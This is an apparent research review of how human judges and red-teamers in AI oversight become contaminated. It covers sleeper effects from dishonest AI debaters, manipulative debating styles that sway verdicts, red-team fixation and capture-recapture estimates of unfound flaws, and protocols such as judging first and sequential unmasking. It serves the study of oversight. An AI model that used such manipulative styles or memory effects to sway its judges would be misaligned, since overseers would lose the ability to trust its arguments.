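*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific claim, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

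| Experiment | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | about 50% → 84% | about 50% → 74% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate did better than consultancy in all three studies, though Michael's team found no difference when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Rahman's results also suggest that an opponent helps judges resist a false argument. Among judges with mainstream views, about 13% of initially correct answers became wrong after a debate, compared with 36% after consultancy.

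But 42% of the judges in Carro's experiment still chose the false statement after the debate. More confident judges tended to be more accurate, but a quarter of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were wrong. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them, so a few of the "errors" might be defensible.

Both recent studies also tested AI judges, with mixed results. For example, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy and may have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's. These results matter to developers who want to automate judging, but they provide no information about human memory.

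### What sways a judge during a debate

Michael and colleagues examined the debates that judges had decided wrongly. In 38% of them, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater appealed to the judge's mistaken intuition, and in 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. The researchers had no category for judges who lost track of who had said what, and a transcript would rarely reveal that mistake.

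Judges also respond to how debaters argue. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and named the culprit. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only debates in which the manipulation had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates might show a smaller effect.

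Only 30% of the judges who read a manipulated debate could say which side had used the manipulative style. Of those judges, 48% voted for that side, compared with 63% of the others. Noticing the style may have helped them discount it, though people who already disagreed with a side may also have looked harder for faults in its arguments.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The first speech described the crime using facts that favoured the speaker's side, without accusing anyone. A judge who had not read the story could easily have taken this description as neutral background, which would be a source error within a single debate. But the experiment used only four stories and fixed the order of the sides for each, so a simpler explanation is that the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first were easier. The researchers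 did not ask judges where they got their picture of the crime.

### The sleeper effect

A judge who rejects a false claim during a debate might find it more convincing later. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. A message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time because people remember what it said better than their reason for doubting it. Researchers first reported the effect among American soldiers in the Second World War. An army propaganda film had changed the soldiers' opinions more nine weeks after they saw it than five days after.

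The original explanation of the sleeper effect was that people forgot the source. But in experiments published in 1951, people could still name the distrusted source when asked, so the researchers proposed that the link between message and source had weakened. On this account, the sleeper effect can occur without source misattribution, because a judge might know which debater made a claim but not think of that debater when the claim comes to mind.

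The sleeper effect was hard to reproduce, and some reviewers concluded that it did not exist. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 sets of results to find out when it occurs. On average, people who had a reason to distrust a message agreed with it slightly more at the later test, by 0.08 standard deviations. People who had never seen the message changed by the same amount, so this average is not evidence of a real increase. People who had received the message from a trusted source agreed with it less at the later test, by 0.21 standard deviations, so the gap between trusted and distrusted sources narrowed.

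The increase was larger when people learned of the reason for distrust after reading the message and were able and motivated to think about its content. It was then about 0.25, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 60th percentile. The effect was also stronger when the reason for distrust had at first cancelled most of the message's influence, and weaker in experiments where more people remembered that reason. The length of the delay made no reliable difference, perhaps because people forget the message as well as the source.

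The type of warning also seemed to matter. Agreement rose by 0.22 when a later note had said the message was false, but by only 0.02 when the message came from a distrusted source. Part of this difference is due to timing, because the notes always came after the message and the source was usually named before it.

### A false claim from the losing debater

Suppose two models debate how a wing produces lift. One claims that the air flowing above and below the wing must reach the back edge at the same time. The other replies that smoke in a wind tunnel shows the upper stream arriving first, and the judge picks the second model as the winner. Six weeks later, while writing a reference answer about how a sail drives a boat, the judge remembers the first model's claim but not the evidence against it.

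Debate meets several of the conditions for a sleeper effect. The rebuttal comes after the claim, as the notes in the experiments came after the message. Developers want judges who think hard about the arguments and know something about the subject, and the effect was larger in such people. Some experimenters, including Michael and colleagues, also show judges the correct answer afterwards, which is even closer to a note saying that a message was false.

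*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of fake news warnings, describes a similar risk. According to its title, the warnings "help briefly, but bias returns with time". The study suggests that people may believe a story again once they no longer connect it with the warning.

There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect in debate. Judges know from the start that one debater is defending a false answer, and when people were already distrustful before they received a message, their agreement with it did not increase later. A good rebuttal also gives the judge a fact to remember, such as how the smoke behaved, while a warning may contain only the claim that a message is unreliable. In 96% of the data sets that Kumkale and Albarracín combined, the message presented only one side of the issue, so their results may not apply to a judge who has heard both. None of the debate experiments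 described here tested judges again after a delay.

The sleeper effect also concerns only claims that the judge rejected. The share of Carro's judges who chose the false statement fell from 59% before the debate to 42% after it, but that 42% had no reason to discount the statement and could carry it into later work through ordinary learning. Judges remembering false claims that convinced them may be the more common problem, and a developer who worries only about rejected claims will miss it.

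False claims from the winning side could also go uncorrected, because a judge chooses between two answers and doesn't have to rule on each supporting claim. Michael and colleagues suggest that an opponent's failure to refute a claim makes it seem more reliable, even without explicit evidence. That inference is sensible if the opponent is skilled enough to have noticed an error. But if the opponent is a copy of the same model, its silence is weaker evidence, and the judge may later remember the claim as established in the debate.

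### One debate or many

Within a single debate, losing track of sources is probably a minor risk. Rahman's sessions took about 11 minutes each, and Michael's judges had the transcript and quotations on screen when they decided. A judge who has forgotten who made a claim can look it up. The greater danger is that a judge overlooks an argument or doesn't think to check it.

Even a short delay may matter if the judge can't see the transcript. *The continued influence effect and situation models*, a study of how people use corrected information, put 45 minutes of other tasks before a test because earlier work suggested that the immediate effects of a source's credibility would disappear by then. That was an assumption of the design, and the participants were not debate judges. But Rahman's participants completed an average of 8.8 debates, and nine in a row would take more than an hour and a half.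 By the last debate, a judge could be relying on a claim from the first without remembering whether a debater had refuted it.

Over weeks of judging, more time passes between reading a claim and recalling it, and the same topics may return. Judges may also label data or write reference answers between debates, with no transcript in front of them. By then they would have read many false claims, because each debate assigns a debater to defend a wrong answer. Raters who compare ordinary answers also read a model's mistakes, but debate judges read the best case a model can make for them.

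Experimenters usually design their studies to avoid this problem. Michael and colleagues let each person judge only one question about each story, to prevent "information leakage between debates". Carro's team gave each judge a single debate for a similar reason, and each of the detective-story judges also saw only one. These designs are good for measuring the effect of a debate, but their results describe judges with little or no earlier exposure to the topic.

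Rahman's experiment is the exception, because its judges returned repeatedly to claims about COVID-19. The main analysis accounted for differences in judges' ability but did not test whether claims from one session affected answers in the next. Researchers could check this in such data by finding pairs of related claims and comparing judges who saw them in different orders.

Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate affects answers to related questions immediately afterwards. In one version, people read a debate about one claim and then answered a different question on the same topic. After a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, for example, the question might concern an accident in 2000. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% before the debate. The researchers think this suggests that the benefit transfers, but the result was not reliably better than chance.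 If debates do change what judges believe about a whole topic, mistakes could also spread to related questions.

A developer running many debates could not easily use a new judge for each one. In Michael's study, the two best judges judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them, and the researchers recommend more training for judges. Developers would therefore want to keep experienced judges, who would also have the most past debates to confuse with one another.

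### Quotations, transcripts and cross-examination

Highlighted quotations let a judge separate what a text says from what a debater says about it. But the judge can verify only the wording, and a debater can still leave out the passage that matters. In Michael's study, human consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did (402 characters compared with 362), yet their judges were less accurate. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Quotations were more useful in debates, where an opponent could supply the ones left out.

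It is unclear whether judges remember weeks later which statements were quotations. The source monitoring framework suggests that the yellow highlighting could help them, because it is a distinctive visual detail. But if every debate uses the same yellow, it won't help a judge remember which story or debater a passage came from. Judges may also remember the gist of an argument but forget which parts the debater quoted. Also, many questions, such as whether a plan is wise, have no text that could settle them.

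A transcript is a complete record of who said what, but it can correct a judge's memory only if the judge consults it. A judge who believes they learned about the two streams of air at school has no reason to search old debates. A reminder might help a judge who still knows the source but has stopped connecting it with the claim. In a 1953 experiment that Kumkale and Albarracín include, agreement with a distrusted source fell by 0.21 among people reminded of the source just before the later test and rose by 0.11 among those who were not. Neither change was statistically reliable, and the message was not part of a debate.

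Cross-examination lets one debater question the other about an earlier statement. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, and the judge sees the answers. The copy has not seen the later arguments, so it can't reinterpret its statement to suit them. This should help the judge tell what each debater claimed and when.

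This kind of cross-examination could help or harm a judge's memory. A judge who watches a debater fail to defend a claim may remember the failure along with the claim. But questioning also repeats the claim, and repetition can make a false statement seem truer. None of the human experiments described here compared debates with and without such questioning, even for immediate accuracy.

Letting judges take part in the debate may cause a similar problem. Michael's judges wrote comments explaining how they interpreted the debate, and Rahman's wrote a justification for each verdict. Putting a debater's argument into one's own words resembles the reworking that led people to claim others' ideas as their own in Perfect and Stark's experiments. In Khan's study, letting judges comment between rounds made little difference to human accuracy, so a developer could leave out the comments if they proved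 to harm memory.

Researchers could test all of these measures by randomly assigning judges to debates with highlighted or plain quotations, and with or without cross-examination, and inviting them back a few weeks later. The judges would then rate how likely various claims were to be true, including claims from the debates and similar ones they had never seen. After that, they would say where they had come across each claim and whether a debater had quoted evidence for it, merely asserted it or failed to defend it. If judges believed a rejected claim more than they had just after the debate, but could still name the debater who made it, that would suggest a sleeper effect. If they credited the claim to a textbook or to their own knowledge, they would have misattributed its source.

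## Do red-teamers stay independent after seeing earlier attacks and outputs?

Red-teamers are paid to take the role of an attacker and find a model's failures. According to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), they now look for harmful, biased or misleading behaviour as well as security flaws. They have to think of attacks nobody has tried, unlike debate judges, who choose between arguments that models supply. But before they start, they may read examples in their instructions, lists of known flaws, colleagues' reports and outputs from the model they are testing.

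Developers use several testers because each one misses some flaws, and testers who think differently miss different ones. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk compared language models with its own code scanner. Claude Opus 4.6 found everything the scanner had found in ten of 17 categories of flaw, and nothing in another four. Snyk used the scanner's results as the reference, so these figures don't measure what the scanner missed. Using several testers also lets a developer estimate how many flaws nobody has found, but only if the testers work independently. Testers who share ideas add less than independent testers would, as do raters who share errors.

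### Repeating ideas while trying to be original

The closest laboratory parallel is the generate-new task, in which people try to produce ideas that nobody offered earlier. In the 1997 experiments by Marsh, Landau and Hicks, people confused sources more while inventing solutions than while identifying where ideas came from. Marsh, Ward and Landau (1999) report in *The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task* that about 20% of the ideas people offered as new after a week were repeats. When people had to say where each idea had come from, they claimed other people's ideas as their own in at most a few per cent of cases. The gap is wide, although the two percentages have different denominators.

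A red-teamer who reports a "new" flaw might therefore recognise it as an old one if they checked the list of known flaws afterwards. Such a repeat does little harm if someone matches it against the list. It does more harm if the developer treats it as independent evidence, or if the red-teamer's whole search stays close to what they have read.

### Fixation on examples

Examples can shape people's ideas even when people don't copy them whole. Psychologists call this conformity, or design fixation when it occurs in design tasks. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, asked students to draw creatures for an imaginary planet. Some first spent 90 seconds looking at three examples, all with four legs, antennae and a tail. On average, each feature appeared in 24% of the drawings by students who saw the examples, compared with 11%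 for those who did not. A 23-minute delay between seeing the examples and drawing did not reliably weaken the effect.

In another experiment, the researchers told some students that examples restrict creativity and asked them for ideas as different as possible from the ones they had seen.

| What students saw and heard | Average share of drawings with each feature |
|---|---|
| No examples | 16% |
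| Examples | 25% |
| Examples, with a request to be different | 33% |
| Examples, with a request to be similar | 44% |

Asking students to be different didn't help. With only 20 students in each group, the rise from 25% to 33% could easily be due to chance, and the gap between 16% and 25% was not quite reliable either. But the students who were trying to be different used the features reliably more often than those who had seen no examples.

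Marsh, Landau and Hicks obtained a similar result in 1996. As Kulkarni, Dow and Klemmer (2012) explain in *Early and Repeated Exposure to Examples Improves Creative Work*, people who saw examples drew fewer common features, such as noses and mouths, but no fewer unusual ones, such as propellers. If red-teamers respond in the same way, reading earlier findings would mostly make them miss flaws that other testers are likely to find anyway.

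Research on designers is less reassuring. In a 1991 study that Smith and colleagues summarise, Jansson and Smith showed engineering students and professional designers an example before they began work. The participants copied even its unsuitable features, including ones they had been told not to use. Those shown a measuring cup for blind people that had no overflow device tended to leave one out of their own designs. Red-teamers could similarly reproduce the gaps in an earlier report. If it covers medical and legal advice, the next tester may not think to check financial advice.

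Fixation can occur without source misattribution. Marsh and colleagues had people study made-up words that shared features such as an ending, then invent new words without those features. People had difficulty avoiding the features even though they could list them. A red-teamer could likewise remember exactly which report an idea came from and still try only similar attacks.

Examples may also reduce variety by using up part of the pool of possible ideas before people start, a simpler explanation that *Exposure effects in design idea generation* contrasts with unconscious conformity. If a red team's later findings are all alike, the testers may be fixated, or they may have already found most of the other flaws within their reach.

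### When testers ask AI for ideas

Red-teamers who ask the same chatbot for suggestions may end up with similar ideas without reading one another's work. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. These writers' stories got better ratings for creativity and writing than stories written without AI, but were more alike. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) puts the increase in similarity at only 0.7 to 0.9 points, on a score that averaged about 90 for people who wrote without AI. It also reports a modified version of the experiment with 97 writers, in which the ideas came from a model playing varied characters. The resulting stories were no more alike than those of people working alone.

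Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined the early research and found that AI help reduced the diversity of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect but one based on only four studies. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small effect, which *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026) reports as 0.33 standard deviations. The effect was stronger in tasks that restricted what people could write about, and it might continue after they stop using AI. Looking for one named kind of failure is a restricted task, so the average may understate the risk for red teams.

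The loss of variety also depends on what the AI does. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people's metaphors were most alike when AI supplied the ideas, but stayed varied when people supplied the ideas and AI polished the wording. A red-teamer who lets a chatbot tidy up a report therefore probably risks less than one who lets it suggest what to test.

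Payment can restore some of the variety. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran two randomised trials with 600 people in total. Among people with AI help, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied texts than those rewarded for quality, although the difference was reliable only in the larger trial. Even the group rewarded for originality wrote less varied texts than people without AI. Paying red-teamers only for new finds could encourage them to search more widely, but it probably wouldn't help them remember what they had read. In Stark and colleagues' experiment, a reward for avoiding plagiarism reduced plagiarism only slightly.

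A red team could also use several models. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's new product ideas were less varied than people's. Pooling ideas from different companies' models increased the variety, as did giving a model varied characters or constraints.

### How varied are red teams' findings?

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which used human testers. The instructions ranged from a general request to make the AI behave badly to a single named risk, and from no examples to complete sample attacks. The researchers then gave an AI agent 45 sets of instructions. Its attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% of the time when they did not.

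This is some evidence for showing testers earlier attacks, but a success rate doesn't measure how many different flaws were found. An agent can raise its rate by exploiting the same weakness repeatedly. The instructions with examples also came from different original texts, so the examples may not have caused the difference. Feffer and colleagues point out that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find. Testers may report few harms in some area because of what the developer asked them to look for.

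On standard benchmarks, automated testers find more flaws than people do, faster and at lower cost. But *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) warns that tests may be designed around people who differ from the system's eventual users, and compares this to the exclusion of women from clinical trials. Adding more testers wouldn't fix this mismatch if they all worked from the same description of the users.

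Automated testers can vary their attacks widely. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini took 98 different routes in 100 attempts on the same target. It fully succeeded in 56% of them, while Gemini Flash-Lite, which varied less, succeeded in 85%. However, the number of routes into one target doesn't show how many flaws a tester has found. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures this variety more directly, by how many of six threat categories a tool reaches and how far its finds are from known ones. Developers could apply both measures to human testers without relying on the testers' memory of where an idea came from.

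None of these studies compared human red-teamers who had read earlier findings with those who had not. The prediction that exposure narrows red-teamers' search is based on studies of students, designers and writers.

### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Ecologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking the fish they catch, releasing them and counting how many marked ones are in a second catch. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Eick and colleagues brought this method, called capture-recapture, to software inspection by treating each inspector's list of defects as a catch.

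Suppose two red-teamers, Priya and Leo, test the same model. Priya finds n1 flaws, Leo finds n2, and m flaws are on both lists. If they work independently and all flaws are equally easy to find, Leo should find about the same share of Priya's flaws (m / n1) as of all the flaws that exist (n2 / N). Setting these shares equal gives the estimated total:

N = n1 × n2 / m

If Priya and Leo each find 30 flaws and 9 are the same, the estimated total is 30 × 30 / 9 = 100. If Leo has read Priya's report and this raises the overlap to 18, the estimate falls to 50, even though the model has just as many flaws as before. If the developer instead tells Leo to avoid the flaws Priya found, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. The table assumes that the model really has 100 flaws and that Leo always finds 30.

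| What Leo does | Flaws on both lists | Estimated total | Different flaws found | Estimated flaws left | Flaws really left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works independently | 9 | 100 | 51 | 49 | 49 |
| Follows Priya's report | 18 | 50 | 42 | 8 | 58 |
| Tries to avoid Priya's flaws | 3 | 300 | 57 | 243 | 43 |

The error that makes the model look safer comes from the pair who found the fewest flaws. In general, if testers find the same flaws k times as often as they would by chance, the estimate is the true total divided by k. If Leo avoids all of Priya's flaws, the formula divides by zero. A version for small samples, the Chapman estimate, prevents this:

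N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

But with no overlap it would put the total at 960, so it doesn't correct for the instruction.

For the overlap to reach 18, Leo would have to get about half of his finds from Priya's report, which is a lot of influence. If he got six of his 30 from it and found the rest independently, the overlap would be about 12 and the estimate about 74. Six in 30 is 20%, the same as the proportion of repeated ideas in the 1997 experiment, though some of those repeats may have been coincidences.

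A large overlap also doesn't prove that one tester influenced the other. Suppose that 20 of the 100 flaws are easy, and that each tester has a 90% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 15% chance of finding each of the other 80. On average, Priya and Leo would each find 30 flaws and have 18 in common, even if neither had seen any earlier attacks or outputs. The estimate would again be 50. It also leaves out flaws that neither tester could ever find, such as those that appear only in a language neither speaks.

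The developer also has to decide when two findings count as the same flaw. If two different questions produce the same dangerous advice, counting them separately lowers the overlap and raises the estimate. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), the method requires the number of defects that each inspector alone found and the number that both found. A team can't calculate the estimate from a merged list of flaws that doesn't name everyone who found each one.

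*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) nevertheless extends the method to AI, applying it to incomplete logs of agents' actions. In red-teaming, comparing estimates from before and after a fix would be safest if the testers in both rounds had read equally little about earlier attacks. Otherwise, a developer could mistake the effect of a widely shared report for an improvement in the model.

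### The case for sharing

A developer who wants to find flaws rather than count them has good reasons to share earlier findings. When Priya and Leo worked independently, 9 of Leo's 30 finds were already on Priya's list. If he had known about those 9, he could have spent the time looking for new flaws or investigating one of Priya's more deeply.

Examples can also improve people's work. Kulkarni and colleagues asked 81 online participants to draw aliens in two seven-minute sessions. Some saw examples before the first session, some before the second, some before both, and some never. Seeing examples at the start raised the average creativity rating from 3.71 to 4.10 out of 7, and seeing them before both sessions raised it to 4.22. People who saw examples at the start also made fewer drawings, about three per session instead of four. In *Fixation or inspiration?*, Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015)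 found a similar trade-off across 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced ideas in fewer categories, but the ideas were more novel. A red team that shares its findings might therefore understand some weaknesses very well but miss whole areas.

As a compromise, testers could work alone first and read earlier findings later, which would keep their first lists usable for an estimate. However, in the alien-drawing study, participants who saw examples only before the second session got no reliable creative benefit. Drawing aliens for a few minutes is very different from testing a model, though, and red-teamers would at least learn which flaws to stop looking for. A developer could also avoid the problem by giving the reports to only some testers.

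### Other kinds of independence

Capture-recapture requires testers to be cognitively independent, meaning that one tester's ideas don't depend on another's. This differs from financial independence, where testers' pay doesn't depend on a favourable result, and from institutional independence, where testers don't answer to the people who built the system. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports, from interviews with 15 red-teamers, that the boundaries between red teams, which attack a system, and blue teams, which defend it, are blurred. People who do both jobs may hesitate to report an embarrassing flaw, which is an institutional problem. Their cognitive independence also suffers because they know which flaws their colleagues have already considered.

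An outside firm with no stake in the result can still lose its cognitive independence by reading the developer's list of known flaws. An employee may keep theirs if they have read nothing, but they may also have more to lose by reporting what they find. A right to publish can protect testers from pressure, and a declaration of interests can reveal who pays them, but the developer cannot learn from either what the testers have read. Firms with separate owners and contracts could still produce overlapping lists if their staff all asked the same chatbot what to test.

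## Which protocols could prevent or detect contamination?

Developers can control what raters read before they judge and keep records that don't depend on memory, although they can't stop raters from forgetting where they read something. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from doctors, students and online workers who answered with AI advice on the screen, so it bears more on anchoring and deference than on forgotten sources.

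### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In the simplest protocol, a rater sees the item without any AI help and records a judgment and a confidence level. The tool shows the model's label or critique only afterward. The rater may then change the judgment, and the developer keeps both versions. This protocol targets anchoring and deference on the current item, but it can't remove a claim that the rater absorbed earlier.

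Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea and two similar ones. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing, because they push people to think before accepting advice.

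| | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right when the AI was wrong | Right on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% | 57% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people using these designs probably also rejected more good suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues found no reliable differences between the three designs, so the improvement can't be attributed to deciding first alone. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

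A later experiment is closer to rating work and less encouraging. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, had 34 employees of a large company write answers to staff questions about benefits and travel, the kind of text developers use to train a support chatbot. Each person completed eight tasks with a reference document and a model's suggested answer, which was wrong in four of them. Wrong suggestions lowered answer quality from 5.8 to 4.3 on a six-question checklist. Having people write their own answer first did not reliably reduce the damage. However, only about a third of the participants tried this design, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

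Some participants added the model's false answer to their own correct one. Another participant first wrote that they did not have the information, then saw the suggestion and submitted its invented claim about reduced benefits. In such cases the first draft is better data than the final answer. The main advantage of judging first may therefore be that it gives the developer a label the suggestion couldn't have affected, even if the rater later changes their answer.

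The two versions also let a developer count harmful changes. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making* (2024) counted how often people's correct unaided estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue slides became wrong after they saw a wrong AI prediction. Raters could not report all such changes themselves. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people whose first rankings differed most from an AI's moved furthest towards it (a correlation of 0.40), but they considered its advice less sound and did not reliably report feeling more influenced. Part of that correlation is inevitable, because someone who starts further away has more room to move.

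Besides adding a step, the protocol can lead people to anchor on their own first judgments. Clinicians interviewed for *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* tended to stick to the list of diagnoses they had made unaided. A rater may likewise stick to a poor first judgment.

### Reading order in radiology

Radiologists have argued for years over the same choice between concurrent reading, where they see the AI's results while examining the scan, and second reading, where they see them only afterwards. According to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from a European professional society, several studies found concurrent reading faster and only minimally less accurate, though these studies often compared just one task.

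Bad advice can make even experts much less accurate. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

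*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders directly by having 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of 40 dogs. Radiologists who saw the AI's flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who first made a provisional diagnosis. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, seeing the flags from the start raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the AI was right and lowered it from 66% to 62% when it was wrong. Both the differences and the experiment were small. Judging first took about as long, with a median of 152 seconds per image compared with 139, but radiologists who did this found the AI less useful.

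After seeing the flags, the radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 judgments, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. Their final answers stayed nearly independent of the AI's, which would help a developer who wants to find a model's errors. This independence was less good for the dogs, because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists.

Doctors in another trial were much more willing to revise. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to consult a chatbot before or after assessing difficult cases themselves. Those who consulted it first scored 85%. Those who consulted it second scored 75% on their own and 82% afterward. The three-point difference in final scores was not reliable, but doctors who saw the AI first did reliably better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among those who saw it second,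 scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The chatbot wrote them a comparison of its assessment and theirs, and they had to explicitly keep or revise their answers, which may be why they revised more than Fogliato's radiologists did.

Everett and colleagues also noticed from the transcripts that the chatbot's supposedly independent analysis seemed to follow the doctors' own answers, which the doctors had pasted in along with the case. A labelling tool should therefore generate the model's judgment before the model receives the rater's.

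A hospital wants the best final diagnosis, so it has reason to prefer whichever order produces it. A feedback project can train the model on the final judgment and use the first to measure how often the model is wrong.

### Sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists face a similar problem when they compare a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's clear one. An examiner who has studied the suspect's print may "see" its features in the smudge. *Biased and Biasing* reports that this kind of circular reasoning contributed to the FBI's false identification of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, and that the FBI adopted a stricter order of work partly as a result.

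Forensic scientists proposed sequential unmasking in 2008, and Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a stricter version with four other researchers. In linear sequential unmasking, the examiner works as follows:

1. Examine the evidence from the crime scene alone and write down its features.
2. State how confident each of these judgments is.
3. See the suspect's sample as late as possible, and only when the comparison requires it.
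4. Record every later change to the original notes, within limits set beforehand.

The newer version limits the changes examiners can make. The older one let them change anything they documented, but as Dror and colleagues point out, documenting a biased change doesn't make it less biased. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to their notes but not delete from them. It could also let examiners revise tentative judgments freely but require a colleague who hasn't seen the suspect's sample to review any reversal of a confident one.

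A 2021 extension by Dror and Kukucka also covers other kinds of information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should begin with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For example, a pathologist examines the body before hearing anyone's account of the death.

A rater who grades summaries could follow the same order. They would read the article, list its main points, read and grade the summary, and only then open a model's critique. If the critique persuaded them to reverse a confident grade, a second rater would regrade the summary without seeing the critique. These steps are meant to catch a failure that judging first can miss, in which the critique changes what the rater believes the article said as well as the grade. Writing the list takes time, and the second rater must be paid.

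The 2015 paper is a proposal and doesn't test whether the limits reduce error. CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, has published a worksheet for the 2021 version. When the developers announced that version, they were still looking for laboratories to try it. The procedure also relies on the first step being uncontaminated. A suspect's fingerprint can be kept in a sealed envelope during that step, but a rater who has read a model's answers for weeks has already been exposed to them before the first reading.

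### Logging who wrote what

A developer who records the work as it happens doesn't need to rely on raters' memories. HaLLMark, a writing tool by Hoque and colleagues, keeps a history of a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions. Zindulka and colleagues note that its designers wanted to support accountability, ownership and compliance with publishers' policies, and did not consider memory. The same kind of record could show where a rater's text came from when the rater can't tell.

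A log of copying alone would miss too much. Ashktorab's team recorded every click on a button that copied the AI's suggestion, then judged by hand whether each final answer had used the suggestion.

| | Clicked "copy" | Did not click "copy" |
|---|---|---|
| Used the suggestion | 97 answers | 45 answers |
| Did not use it | 10 answers | 120 answers |

People had used the suggestion in 142 answers, but in 45 of these (32%) the log recorded no copying because they had typed or rephrased it. Rephrasing is also the kind of work that most increases claiming errors. A useful log must therefore save everything the tool displayed to each rater and when, not only what the rater pasted.

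The developer could then search a rater's reading history for the claims in a new reference answer. For the answer about wings, the search would find Monday's explanation of the two air streams. A match identifies a sentence that someone should check, but it doesn't prove that the rater took the claim from that explanation, since many people learn it at school. Ashktorab and colleagues found matching by hand too slow for large projects and suggest using a language model with human oversight. That seems reasonable here, because matching claims doesn't require determining whether they are true.

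Such a log intrudes on workers' privacy, particularly if it records every keystroke. It also does not cover any chatbot a rater used at home.

### Asking for the source of each reason

A form could ask raters to give a source for every factual claim in a reference answer or rubric, choosing from a document they have just checked, a model's output, earlier knowledge or "not sure". This targets the habit of writing down whatever comes to mind without wondering where it came from. Laboratory evidence only partly supports this, because paying attention to sources reduced plagiarism while people were inventing solutions but did not prevent them from claiming others' ideas as their own after improving them.

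The closest test with AI concerns suggestions that are still on the screen. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) randomly assigned some students to justify each AI writing suggestion they accepted, and others only to accept or reject each of eight suggestions. A justification shows why someone finds a suggestion good at the time, but not whether they will remember a week later that it was a suggestion.

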